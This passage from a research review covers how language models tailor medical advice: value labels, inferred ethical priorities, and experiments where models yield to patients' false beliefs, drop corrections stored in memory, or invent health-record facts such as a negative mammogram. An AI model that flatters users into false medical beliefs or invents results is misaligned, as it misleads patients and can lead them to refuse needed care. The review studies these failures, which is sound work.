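None of the gains was statistically significant, and the largest was one more statement out of eight. The auditor could not have helped, because Basu recorded its criticisms but never passed them back to the model. That trial amounts to an accidental repeat of the original run, yet 2 of its 13 scores changed. This gives a rough estimate of the model's instability floor, which is how often it changes its answer when the same case is rerun unchanged. The five real changes to the prompt altered between 2 and 5 scores each, so some of their apparent effect may be noise.

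Prompting worked much better in an earlier study of 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared older versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaMA with the majority view of five physicians. The models agreed with the physicians on 22 to 27 cases at first, and on 38 to 40 after the researchers revised the prompts. But the researchers kept revising until they could not reduce the disagreements further, and they measured the improvement on the same cases. In one case, a nine-year-old needed non-urgent surgery on a broken elbow. The original prompt asked whether the surgeon could go ahead, while the revised one asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent", which gives the answer away. Researchers can evidently write prompts that lead a model to an answer they already know, but no such answer is available when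 a patient consults a chatbot.

### Labels for a model's values

Basu intended the measurements to fill in a proposed label for medical AI, similar to the nutrition label on food. The proposal, "Values In the Model", appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2026. Isaac Kohane of Harvard led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* proposes a label showing whether a system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, whether it puts autonomy above preventing harm, and how much weight it gives to saving resources. Developers would disclose any viewpoint they had built in. The rest of the label would be based on testing the system on a large set of vignettes that patients, clinicians, insurers and others had also answered. A hospital could then see, for example, that a model's answers usually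 match those of insurers when insurers and patients disagree.

To show why a label is needed, the article describes a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and perhaps physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the patient cannot detect the financial motive from the advice alone, but a label could reveal it.

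A label that reports only a model's default would be less useful to a patient who has already said what she wants, because she needs to know whether the model will act on it. Labels should therefore also report the model's sensitivity to stated values. A single number per model may also mislead, since GPT-5.2 gave itself a 4 in the heart case and a 3 in the cancer case. Testers would also have to replace the vignettes regularly, because published ones tend to end up in the training data of later models.

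### Values inferred from decisions

Basu's scores depend on the models' descriptions of their own advice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on these descriptions by inferring models' priorities from their choices. Its test, ValuePrism, contains 50 cases with two defensible options each, such as whether or not to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 physicians, mostly from American academic medical centres, answered once.

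The method uses four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. It works as follows:

1. Each option gets +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Holding the psychiatric patient gets +1 for beneficence and nonmaleficence, and −1 for autonomy and justice.
2. For each principle, subtracting the second option's number from the first's gives a difference, Δ.
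3. A statistical model finds the four weights, *w*, that best explain the choices. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing the first option equal *w*<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>.
4. A final step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

If a model keeps choosing options that prevent harm but reduce autonomy, its share for nonmaleficence rises and its share for autonomy falls.

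Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. Every case states what the patient or a representative wants, so a low share for autonomy suggests that a model is more likely to override those wishes. The exact shares are uncertain, however, because they depend on how the options are labelled. When eight physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels on average, and the new labels changed the top principle for half of the models. The comparison with physicians was less affected by the relabelling, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from them.

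Chandak and colleagues also tested whether three models' decisions depend on the values in a case. They either reworded the value-laden sentences in the vignettes or reversed their meaning. Rewording changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when they reran the original cases. Reversing the meaning changed 23%, so the models were responding to more than phrasing. As with Basu's scores, nobody has established how many decisions should have changed, since other facts in a case may rightly settle the decision.

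Models differed less in a broader audit. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 short dilemmas and asked whether to take a proposed action. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 answered yes 39% to 44% of the time, with no significant differences between them. The much smaller Llama-3-8B answered yes only 17% of the time. On average, two models agreed on 79% of cases. The researchers set no correct answers, and only 20 of the dilemmas concerned clinical practice, so the audit provides little evidence on whether models serve a particular patient. It does add to the doubts about single runs, because DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer in all three runs in only 85% of cases, even on the setting that minimises randomness.

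Models can also broadly agree with experts while having different priorities. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models' judgements of patients' blood-sugar control matched an expert risk index better than older models' did. Some models still differed from the index in how they weighed slightly low blood sugar against slightly high blood sugar.

### Three kinds of pluralism

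*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism, which are ways a model could respect differences between reasonable people who disagree. Later studies of medical advice have adopted them. Here is how each would apply to the woman considering apixaban.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term for the range of political views that the public finds acceptable. The model would give her the case for taking the drug and the case for declining it.
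- **Steerable pluralism** means adapting the answer to a given value or perspective. Once she says how much worse a bleed would be for her than a stroke, the model would work out which option suits her.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. If 80% of similar patients would take apixaban, the model would recommend it in 80% of conversations.

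Tailoring needs steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation under it. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it would make the advice a patient receives depend on chance. In 24 of the 50 ValuePrism cases, neither option won the support of more than 70% of the physicians, while a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Such consistency is fine when the same patient is asking, but it is a fault if patients with different values all get the same answer.

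Overton pluralism still matters, because a patient who has not made up her mind needs to see the options before anyone can adapt advice to her values. Models already do fairly well at presenting them. In ValuePrism, their explanations mentioned on average 86% of the principles at stake, counting both sides equally. Chandak and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can reliably steer the models' decisions.

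Steering has its own risks. Sorensen and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which values a user may steer a model towards, and that steering by broad categories can stereotype people. The risk of stereotyping is a reason to ask a patient how much she fears bleeding rather than infer it from her age or religion.

### VITAL and EthosAgents

The largest health test covering all three kinds is *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), which draws on existing surveys, polls and moral scenarios. Of its 18,846 items, 15,340 test steerability. Topics include refusing vaccination, growing organs for transplant in genetically engineered animals, and what to do about a severely overweight 12-year-old who won't diet. Human reviewers judged about 80% of a sample to be about health, and the doubtful items included "Spanking my children".

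Shetty and colleagues tested eight models, all now old and most of them small. They compared a simple instruction to reflect diverse values with ModPlural, a more elaborate method in which a main model draws on several others fine-tuned to represent different communities. The simple instruction generally did better on the Overton and steerable tests, but the best Overton result still covered only 41% of the relevant values. The scoring also favours long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to match a value.

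*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called EthosAgents on VITAL. The method replaces the fine-tuned models with six characters that a language model invents for each question, such as a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing. For a steerable question, the main model picks the most relevant character and bases its answer on what that character would say. EthosAgents had the best steerable accuracy for at least six of seven models, at 58% to 67%.

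The Overton results were mixed. EthosAgents raised Qwen2.5-7B's coverage from 32% to 44%, but lowered Gemma-7B's from 39% to 30% and ChatGPT's from 27% to 21%. Zhong and colleagues also left out the simple instruction that had done so well in the original study. In a comparison of the two papers' figures, EthosAgents scores higher than that instruction on three of the seven models and lower on four.

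Success on VITAL would not show that a model can tailor advice to a patient, because the steerable items test whether it can reflect a given value or answer as members of some group would. Zhong and colleagues say they aim to represent the moral diversity of populations rather than adapt to individuals. A closer test would give models the ValuePrism cases with different instructions about which principles matter most, and check whether their decisions follow those instructions. Chandak and colleagues designed the cases to allow this but left the experiment for later.

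## Experiments on models that agree with the patient too readily

Basu's sensitivity index cannot distinguish respect for a patient's values from agreement with her mistakes. Making that distinction requires test cases in which the user is wrong about something.

### Values and beliefs

When a patient says "I would rather avoid surgery," she is expressing a value, and a model should take her word for it because she is the authority on how much she minds an operation. "This lump is harmless" is a belief about her body, which can be false even if she is confident in it.

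| Patient's statement | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I would rather avoid surgery" | Compares surgery with the other reasonable treatments, explains what she might lose by avoiding it, and helps her choose among the rest | Insists on surgery, or pleases her by claiming that she doesn't need it |
| "This lump is harmless" | Explains that many lumps are harmless but that only an examination can show whether hers is, and advises her to have it checked | Agrees that it sounds harmless and tells her not to worry |

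Patients' values often rest on beliefs. If a patient wants to avoid surgery because she thinks cutting into a tumour makes it spread, the model should correct the belief and then ask whether she still wants to avoid surgery. A patient who dismisses chest pain as indigestion is also stating a belief.

Counting how often a model agrees with its users is a poor way to measure sycophancy, because agreement is sometimes appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement. Before grading the reply, they label each claim, with separate labels for claims that are false, unsupported, disputed among experts, based on values or impossible to check. A model fails if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a different fault, inappropriate pushback.

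### When the user disputes a correct answer

In the largest of the medical experiments, *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of health questions with answers from American government websites. A language model wrote a plausible false claim about each question, and a physician checked the claims. They then tested five models that anyone can download on every question, ten times under each of 48 conditions, for a total of 1.2 million trials. The table shows how often the models endorsed the false claims.

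| Condition | Claim came with the question | Claim came after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| User claims to be a layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| User claims to be a nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| User claims to be a medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| User claims to be a physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| User cites no evidence | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| User cites one invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
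| User cites invented guidelines | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Prompt lacks the verified answer | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Prompt contains the verified answer | 1.3% | 6.3% |

The last row matters most for product design because developers often try to prevent errors by giving a model reliable text to work from. Adding text that contained the right answer cut sycophancy by almost two thirds when the false claim came with the question, but by only about a fifth when the user challenged a correct answer the model had already given.

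Invented evidence had opposite effects in the two settings. Ping and colleagues examined two models' written reasoning and found that more of it addressed the user's claim and sources when the challenge came second. This may be why fake citations did less harm there, but written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answer. As an exception to the pattern, one invented article made Qwen2.5-72B more likely to abandon a correct answer. It is also not settled that later challenges are more dangerous, because SycEval, an earlier test on questions from the same collection, found more sycophancy when the false claim came first.

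Models endorsed 16.6% of false claims about how common diseases are and who is at risk, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other kinds of question. Only 45 of the 500 questions were of this kind, but the finding is worrying for preference-sensitive decisions, which depend on such figures. If the 81-year-old woman considering apixaban insists that hardly anyone with her condition has a stroke, she is making the kind of false claim that the models endorsed most often.

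The models' rates ranged from 0.4% to 14.1% when users challenged a correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate, and it also graded every trial, including its own. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters, one of them a physician, on a sample of 480.

### How wrong the patient's belief is

A sensible model should resist an absurd belief more firmly than a nearly correct one. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested this with 1,391 cases adapted from medical exam questions and case reports:

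1. A model reads a first-person account of symptoms and ranks the five likeliest diagnoses.
2. A second model, playing the patient, says that she believes she has a particular condition.
3. She repeats this more insistently in two more messages, without adding any symptoms, and the first model updates its ranking each time.

The patient's belief could be the correct diagnosis, a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that doesn't exist, such as "Avernex syndrome". These levels differ in how far the belief is from the truth, not in how strongly the patient holds it.

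Across nine models, a close alternative became the leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations. The average across close, unrelated and invented diseases was 23.2%. Eight of the nine models resisted better as the belief became less plausible, but Gemma-3-27B still accepted the invented disease half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations. These two models, which are used in the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, still adopted a close alternative in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively.

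Counting only the conversations in which the model adopted the patient's belief misses much of the damage. In another 19.5% of conversations, the model dropped its first diagnosis for a third one that nobody had suggested. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the model changed its leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because the models often started with a wrong diagnosis on the harder cases. Accuracy on the exam questions, a clearer measure, fell by 11 to 32 percentage points after three messages in favour of a close alternative, and by about 12 for Claude and GPT.

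The most persuasive patient said that she had a rare disease and that doctors had dismissed her for years. Models adopted her belief in 43.0% of conversations. People with rare diseases wait a long time for a diagnosis, so her history is a good reason to re-examine the case, but it isn't evidence for the disease she names. Manoranjan and colleagues describe a real case, reported by The New York Times, in which a chatbot convinced a man with chronic leukaemia that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors whose study the chatbot had misdescribed, and both contradicted the chatbot. The father refused treatment until it was too late.

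These rates are much higher than those in Ping and colleagues' experiment. Repeated objections explain little of the gap, since most changes came after the first one. A more likely reason is that a diagnosis is more open to doubt than the answer to a question with one verified answer. The figures may not apply to everyday use, because the cases contained more clinical detail than most patients would give and the models ran with their reasoning modes turned off.

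### Whether knowing the user makes it worse

In both medical experiments, the models knew almost nothing about the user. Most evidence on the effect of personal context comes from studies of general advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

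| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

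The memory profile was a short description of the student that a model had written from the conversations. For three models, it had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. This may be partly because the prompt told the models to personalise their answers whenever it supplied a profile. Unrelated conversations also made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini more agreeable, so some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. GPT 5.1 shows that the increase isn't inevitable, though its starting rate of 41% leaves room for improvement.

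Bhattacharjee and colleagues more carefully separated the effect of describing a user from the effect of conversation history. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, each containing a claim that invited agreement, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph description of the matching person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, while a description of someone else made little difference. The increase with a matching description ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

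Long personal conversations without a description raised agreement by only 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different person. An equally long series of maths and science questions lowered agreement slightly. When those questions came between the description and the message, the total increase shrank to 2.4 points. A short note about the user, like those memory systems store, therefore seems riskier than a long transcript, particularly if it sits next to the message.

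Two other results are relevant to medicine, although the messages were general. The description raised agreement as much when the stakes were high as when they were moderate. Before any personalisation, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of those who seemed open to it, so models may be least likely to correct the patients who most need it.

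The same study looked for causes in training. In three collections of human judgements, people chose the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often where agreement was appropriate. Instructions for model judges seem a more likely cause. When a model wrote a scoring guide for "supportiveness", the guide rewarded answers that validated users' views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with 20 such guides, and it agreed inappropriately 3 points more often than when they used guides favouring the opposite values. They had picked values likely to show the effect, and randomly chosen values produced no consistent pattern. Other researchers have found that training models for warmth can also increase sycophancy.

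### How memory loses the correction

In a typical memory system, a language model extracts short statements about the user after a conversation, and the software retrieves the ones that seem relevant when she asks something new. Corrections tend to disappear during extraction because it is meant to collect information about the user, so it focuses on what she said and can leave out the chatbot's replies. A mistaken belief then returns months later as a fact about her, without the evidence against it.

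*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark that measures how readily models agree with users' misconceptions. A simulated user defends a misconception while an assistant politely corrects it, and a model later answers a question on the same subject. In one health example, the user claimed that vegetarians and meat-eaters have similar smoking habits, and the assistant replied that their habits often differ. Mem0, a commercial memory system, stored only the user's view. With that note in its prompt, the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one on a question comparing the two groups' health.

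The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

| Added to the prompt | Science and medicine | Everyday moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The increase on science and medicine questions is small in absolute terms. That score combines 200 medical questions with 198 advanced science questions, so it isn't a medical error rate. Among the other models, Qwen 3.5's score rose from 3.5% to 14.4% under Mem0, while MiniMax 2.5's barely changed.

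The moral results are dramatic but harder to interpret, because the items don't clearly separate values from beliefs. In one item, a school bully demands a boy's lunch money. The user has said that it's safer to walk away, but the benchmark's correct answer is to stand up to the bully. A preference for safety is closer to a value than to a factual error, so a model that follows it may be tailoring its advice properly. Other items are less debatable, such as whether to take coins from a father's jar to play an arcade game.

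Bensal and colleagues also tested whether notes cause sycophancy simply because they are short, by replacing the notes with summaries of the whole conversation at various lengths. Sycophancy was roughly half as high with the summaries as with the notes, and shorter summaries were not consistently worse than longer ones, so what is kept seems to matter more than how much. Keeping the correction does not always prevent sycophancy, however. In the smoking example, the Zep system stored both the user's claim and the assistant's objection, and the model still switched to the wrong answer.

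When the user accepted the correction before the conversation ended, Mem0's rate on the moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Suppose the woman who fears bleeding tells a chatbot that blood thinners kill most people who take them. If she later says she misunderstood, the memory will probably record that, but if she leaves unconvinced, it may keep her claim and drop the figures the chatbot gave her.

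### Over-personalisation

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the term over-personalisation for three ways of misusing personal information. One is sycophancy, and the others are bringing up irrelevant personal details and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. A chatbot would bring up irrelevant details if it mentioned the woman's brother when she asked about travel vaccines, and it would repeat itself if it turned every answer into one about bleeding.

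OP-Bench contains 1,700 general test items based on long conversations. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a model without memory has no personal details to misuse and scores almost perfectly on irrelevance. The 100 items with false factual claims are more informative. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the user's error on these items fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. Hu and colleagues also measured how strongly each part of the prompt influences the next word, and found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question.

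PRISK, another general benchmark, measures three risks: irrelevant personal details, sycophancy and preference narrowing, in which a model leaves out options that would be useful to the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a profile of the user, memories of earlier conversations, both or neither. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options judged useful for a given user when it had no personal information, and 34% when it had a profile. The omissions varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. Because patients cannot choose a treatment that nobody mentions, leaving out options could do more harm in medicine than an irrelevant remark.

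PRISK's sycophancy scores fell by 62% on average with personal information, but they warrant more caution because they partly measure how far an answer moves towards the user's preferences. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of answers reversed too. Such a reversal is a fault if the question has a factual answer, but it may be what a patient needs when she is choosing between two reasonable treatments.

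### Attempts to fix it

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, again with GPT-5.2. They also checked whether the model could still answer questions about long past conversations, since a memory system that retained nothing would avoid sycophancy but be useless.

| Change | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral choices | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
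| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's replies as well | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Store a summary of both sides | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, but this version could not update them when new information contradicted the old. To make Mem0 extract notes from the assistant's replies, the researchers relabelled the replies as the user's own messages, and some notes then described a user with conflicting views. A doctor reading such a note might think the patient doubted her own claim when only the chatbot had doubted it.

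In Hu and colleagues' tests, the strongest methods for filtering or condensing memories before the model sees them improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but reduced performance on remembering users' details by up to 8.5%. In medicine, the forgotten detail could be that the patient takes ibuprofen. Wang and colleagues instead told models to consider whether they needed the personal information before answering. This nearly eliminated irrelevant remarks in some models, but GPT-5.4-mini still mentioned only 45% of useful options, compared with 87% without personal information.

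Bensal and colleagues think a memory system that tracks who said what is more promising, though they did not test one. For the woman considering apixaban, it could record that she fears bleeding, that she once thought blood thinners kill most people who take them, and that the chatbot gave her the actual figures. The chatbot could then take her fear into account in later answers without treating her mistaken belief as fact.

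## Experiments that give the model a patient's health record

A health record comes mostly from clinicians, so it is a better source for diagnoses, medicines and test results than memory notes, which are a model's version of what a patient said. But a record can be tens of thousands of words long, contain contradictions, and keep old entries next to the ones that replaced them. In the Google study published in May 2026, Sayres and colleagues tested whether a model gives better answers when it can read the patient's record.

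### Matching questions to records

The researchers took 1,945 records from nine American health systems, with false names and dates in place of the real ones, and paired them with 2,257 questions from three sources:

- 885 were web searches, averaging seven words, such as "Is snoring unhealthy?" A model judged whether each search could plausibly come from someone with a given record, and the researchers kept only the plausible pairs.
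- 516 came from templates based on common requests to Google's Gemini app. A model filled in the blanks with conditions, medicines or test results from the record.
- 856 came from nurses' notes of phone calls. A model picked out the patient's question and put it in the first person, and the researchers cut off the record at the date of the call.

So only the phone questions came from the patients whose records the model read. The selection also favoured questions for which a record is useful, so the results don't cover users who ask on behalf of a friend or about something unrelated to their own history.

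Gemini 3.0 Flash answered each question with no record, with a basic summary (the patient's age, sex, race, diagnoses and medicines), and with the full notes, which were on average 48 times as long as the summary. With either kind of record, the model also received detailed instructions, such as to explain its reasoning and consider other diagnoses. Without a record, it received only the question. This difference could have exaggerated the benefit of records, but the instructions seem to explain little of that benefit. Similar instructions without a record raised the model judge's helpfulness score from 0.18 to 0.26, compared with 0.93 for answers based on the summary.

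### How the raters scored the answers

The model judge and the clinicians both used SHARP, a scheme Google built to test an assistant for its Fitbit activity trackers. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) defines SHARP's five principles.

| Principle | What raters consider |
|---|---|
| Safety | How much harm the user could suffer by acting on the answer, and how likely that is |
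| Helpfulness | Whether the answer is useful, gives clear next steps and motivates the user |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and agree with medical consensus |
| Relevance | Whether the answer deals with the whole question |
| Personalisation | Whether the answer uses personal data well, in a suitable tone and without bias |

The researchers converted the ratings to numbers between −1 and 1. For helpfulness, −1 means "not at all helpful", 0 "moderately helpful", 0.5 "very helpful" and 1 "extremely helpful".

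SHARP does not test in detail whether a model has read a record correctly, so Sayres and colleagues added 16 record-specific checks. Some cover fidelity to the record, such as whether the model gets the facts about the patient right and understands their order in time. Others cover whether it notices missing, contradictory or abnormal data, combines facts usefully, respects allergies and drug interactions, and considers barriers such as cost. No check covers whether the answer fits what the patient values, so together they test tailoring only to medical facts.

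### What the records improved

The table compares the two kinds of rater on the 95 questions that clinicians rated. For harm, 1 means that every answer was harmless.

| Measure | Rater | No record | Summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Clinicians | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness | Model judge | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Clear next steps | Clinicians | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
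| Clear next steps | Model judge | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Overall harm | Clinicians | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Overall harm | Model judge | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Clinicians rated the average answer slightly better than moderately helpful when the model had no health record, and very helpful when it had a summary of one. For example, the researchers paired the search "How can I stop feeling dizzy?" with the record of a woman who was 13 weeks pregnant and at risk of miscarriage. Without the record, the model listed general warning signs but left out blood loss. With the summary, it advised her to call her obstetrician or go to the emergency room if her bleeding suddenly increased.

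The clinicians' ratings of overall harm did not change significantly. If they rated no answer worse than "potentially harmful", their averages correspond to about 20 potentially harmful answers out of 95 without a record, 9 with the summary and 13 with the full notes. A fall from 20 to 9 would matter to patients, but 95 questions are too few to establish it. The study's text describes the clinicians' safety ratings as unchanged, but its figures show a significant improvement with full notes on one of them, the likelihood of harm (p = 0.034).

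The model judge rated answers that used a record much more favourably than the clinicians did. The two gave similar scores for helpfulness and harm when answers were written without a record. With full notes, the judge rated all 95 answers harmless and nearly all of them extremely helpful, while the clinicians did not. The judge's instructions probably contributed, because they called for a low helpfulness rating if an answer was "safe but entirely generic" and defined clear next steps as guidance tailored to the record. An answer written without a record could hardly meet that definition, while one that mentioned the patient's conditions could look good even if its medical advice was mediocre. Winslow and colleagues also warn that an answer's length and formatting can bias model judges. The clinicians' ratings are therefore the better guide to how much records help.

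### How the model misread records

The model judge flagged mistakes about time most often, in 2.79% of answers based on the summary and 5.74% of those based on full notes. The corresponding counts, 69 and 162, would be 3.1% and 7.2% of 2,257 answers, so the true rates are slightly unclear. Either way, full notes led to more of these errors, presumably because they contain more outdated entries.

In one example, a hospital treating a woman for a broken hip changed her blood pressure medicines in May, but by June she was back on her earlier treatment. When she asked in July whether she needed blood tests before her next appointment, the model described the hospital's medicines as her current ones. This did little harm because it only led the model to suggest asking her cardiologist about new tests, but the same mistake could be dangerous if she asked which tablets to take. Another patient,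 who was taking a drug that weakens the immune system, asked about a culture from November. The model wrote that an antibiotic prescribed in August was treating the infection, although that course would have ended long before.

Some of these errors may come from the way the researchers disguised the records. One woman's summary lists seven different names for her, and inconsistent false dates could create contradictions that real records don't have. One pregnant patient's notes put her at about 11 or 17 weeks, depending on the entry. Even so, the model should have pointed out the conflict. Instead, it told her she was 18 to 19 weeks pregnant.

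The model also invented facts, which was rarer but more alarming. One patient asked for her mammogram results, which were not in her record. Working from the summary, the model reported a negative scan from three days earlier and a ten-year breast cancer risk of 2.1%, below the average for her age. With the full notes, it found that her mammogram was overdue and that her sister had breast cancer at 43. A patient who believed the first answer might have skipped a scan she particularly needed.

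The model also attached real facts to the wrong person or date, for example by treating a relative's illness as the patient's own. This mistake would be easy to make with one summary, which lists "Stroke (Mother)" among an 88-year-old woman's past conditions. If the woman considering apixaban had such an entry and the model attributed the stroke to her, her stroke risk score would rise from 4 to 6. The model also made arithmetic errors, such as giving a daily total of 1,200 mg instead of 600 mg for a patient taking two 150 mg tablets twice a day.

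Clinicians noticed a subtler problem, which Sayres and colleagues call tunnel vision. When asked how to treat skin redness, the model's answer covered only causes related to conditions in the summary: hand dermatitis, lymphoedema (swelling from a build-up of fluid) and allergic reactions. It did not clearly tell the patient to have a doctor examine the skin. A clinician rated the answer potentially harmful because a new symptom can have a new cause. The record-specific checks are poorly suited to catching this. The check meant to detect tunnel vision looks for repeated personal details, and another rewards answers that favour the patient's own data over general information, so an answer could pass both while ignoring every illness new to the patient.

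The researchers also tried correcting the answers automatically. The model judge checked each answer, a second model revised those with errors, and the judge checked the revised answers. This reduced time errors in full-record answers from 162 to 4 and unsupported facts from 57 to 23. But the same judge found the errors and assessed the revisions, and no clinician checked them. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* instead describes a system in which one component analyses the patient's data, another applies medical knowledge and a third coaches the user. Separating the calculations from the conversation could help prevent errors like the doubled dose, if the first component reads the record correctly.

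### Tests of products already in use

Google built the model, the rating schemes and the automatic repair, so independent tests would be especially valuable, but there are few. *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on a test that used 60 written vignettes, which cannot show how well ChatGPT Health reads a real patient's record.

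*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes a January 2026 trial in which a columnist connected ten years of his data to ChatGPT Health and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. After he added his medical records, the grade rose to a D, although his doctor considered his risk of a heart attack very low. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. The product also did not retain his age and sex between conversations and sometimes left his recent blood tests out of its analysis. Claude gave him grades between C and B− based on the same kind of watch data.

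One person asking for a letter grade is weak evidence about ordinary medical advice, and OpenAI could not reproduce the swings in the grade. But if the grade changes that much when the data stay the same, a patient cannot tell whether a better grade after connecting her records is due to the records or to chance. This problem showed up in the trial but could not have in Google's study, because Sayres and colleagues compared only one answer per question under each condition.

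The trial also shows that giving a model more of a patient's data can give it more unreliable data. Both products relied heavily on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen he could use during exercise. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, independent researchers have found that such estimates are 13% too low on average. His resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated the jumps as real changes in his health.

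### Whether a short summary is enough

Clinicians in the Google study found answers based on a 269-word summary about as helpful as answers based on almost 13,000 words of full notes. For the web searches, their average rating was lower with full notes (0.23) than with the summary (0.48), but there were only 22 searches, so the difference could be chance. Across all 2,257 questions, the model judge scored answers based on full notes only slightly higher (0.95 versus 0.92).

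This matters because the other 12,700 words may include clinical notes, which can describe a patient's relatives, money troubles, sexual history and state of mind. Konigorski and colleagues call it a paradox that good tailoring requires comprehensive data while privacy requires collecting as little as possible. The conflict looks milder for most of the questions Google tested. If a summary serves the patient equally well, a company needs some other reason to collect the rest of the record. The chance that it might be useful is not enough, because that would justify collecting anything.

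The best argument for giving the model full notes is that rare but crucial facts barely affect average ratings. If the notes changed the right answer to one question in fifty, the average rating across 95 answers would hardly move, even though that one answer could matter more than all the others. The study's published examples allow a rough check of this argument.

| Patient's question | What the full notes added | Did it matter? |
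|---|---|---|
| What are my mammogram results? | The scan was overdue, and her sister had had breast cancer at 43 | Yes, although a model with only the summary could have said that it had no results |
| Why is my blood pressure so low? | Her doctor had already stopped her blood pressure tablets | Yes for the explanation, less clearly for the advice |
| What does a cholesterol level of 223 mean? | Her "good" cholesterol was high and her other risks were low | Little, because the summary showed that she was pregnant, and neither answer advised treatment |

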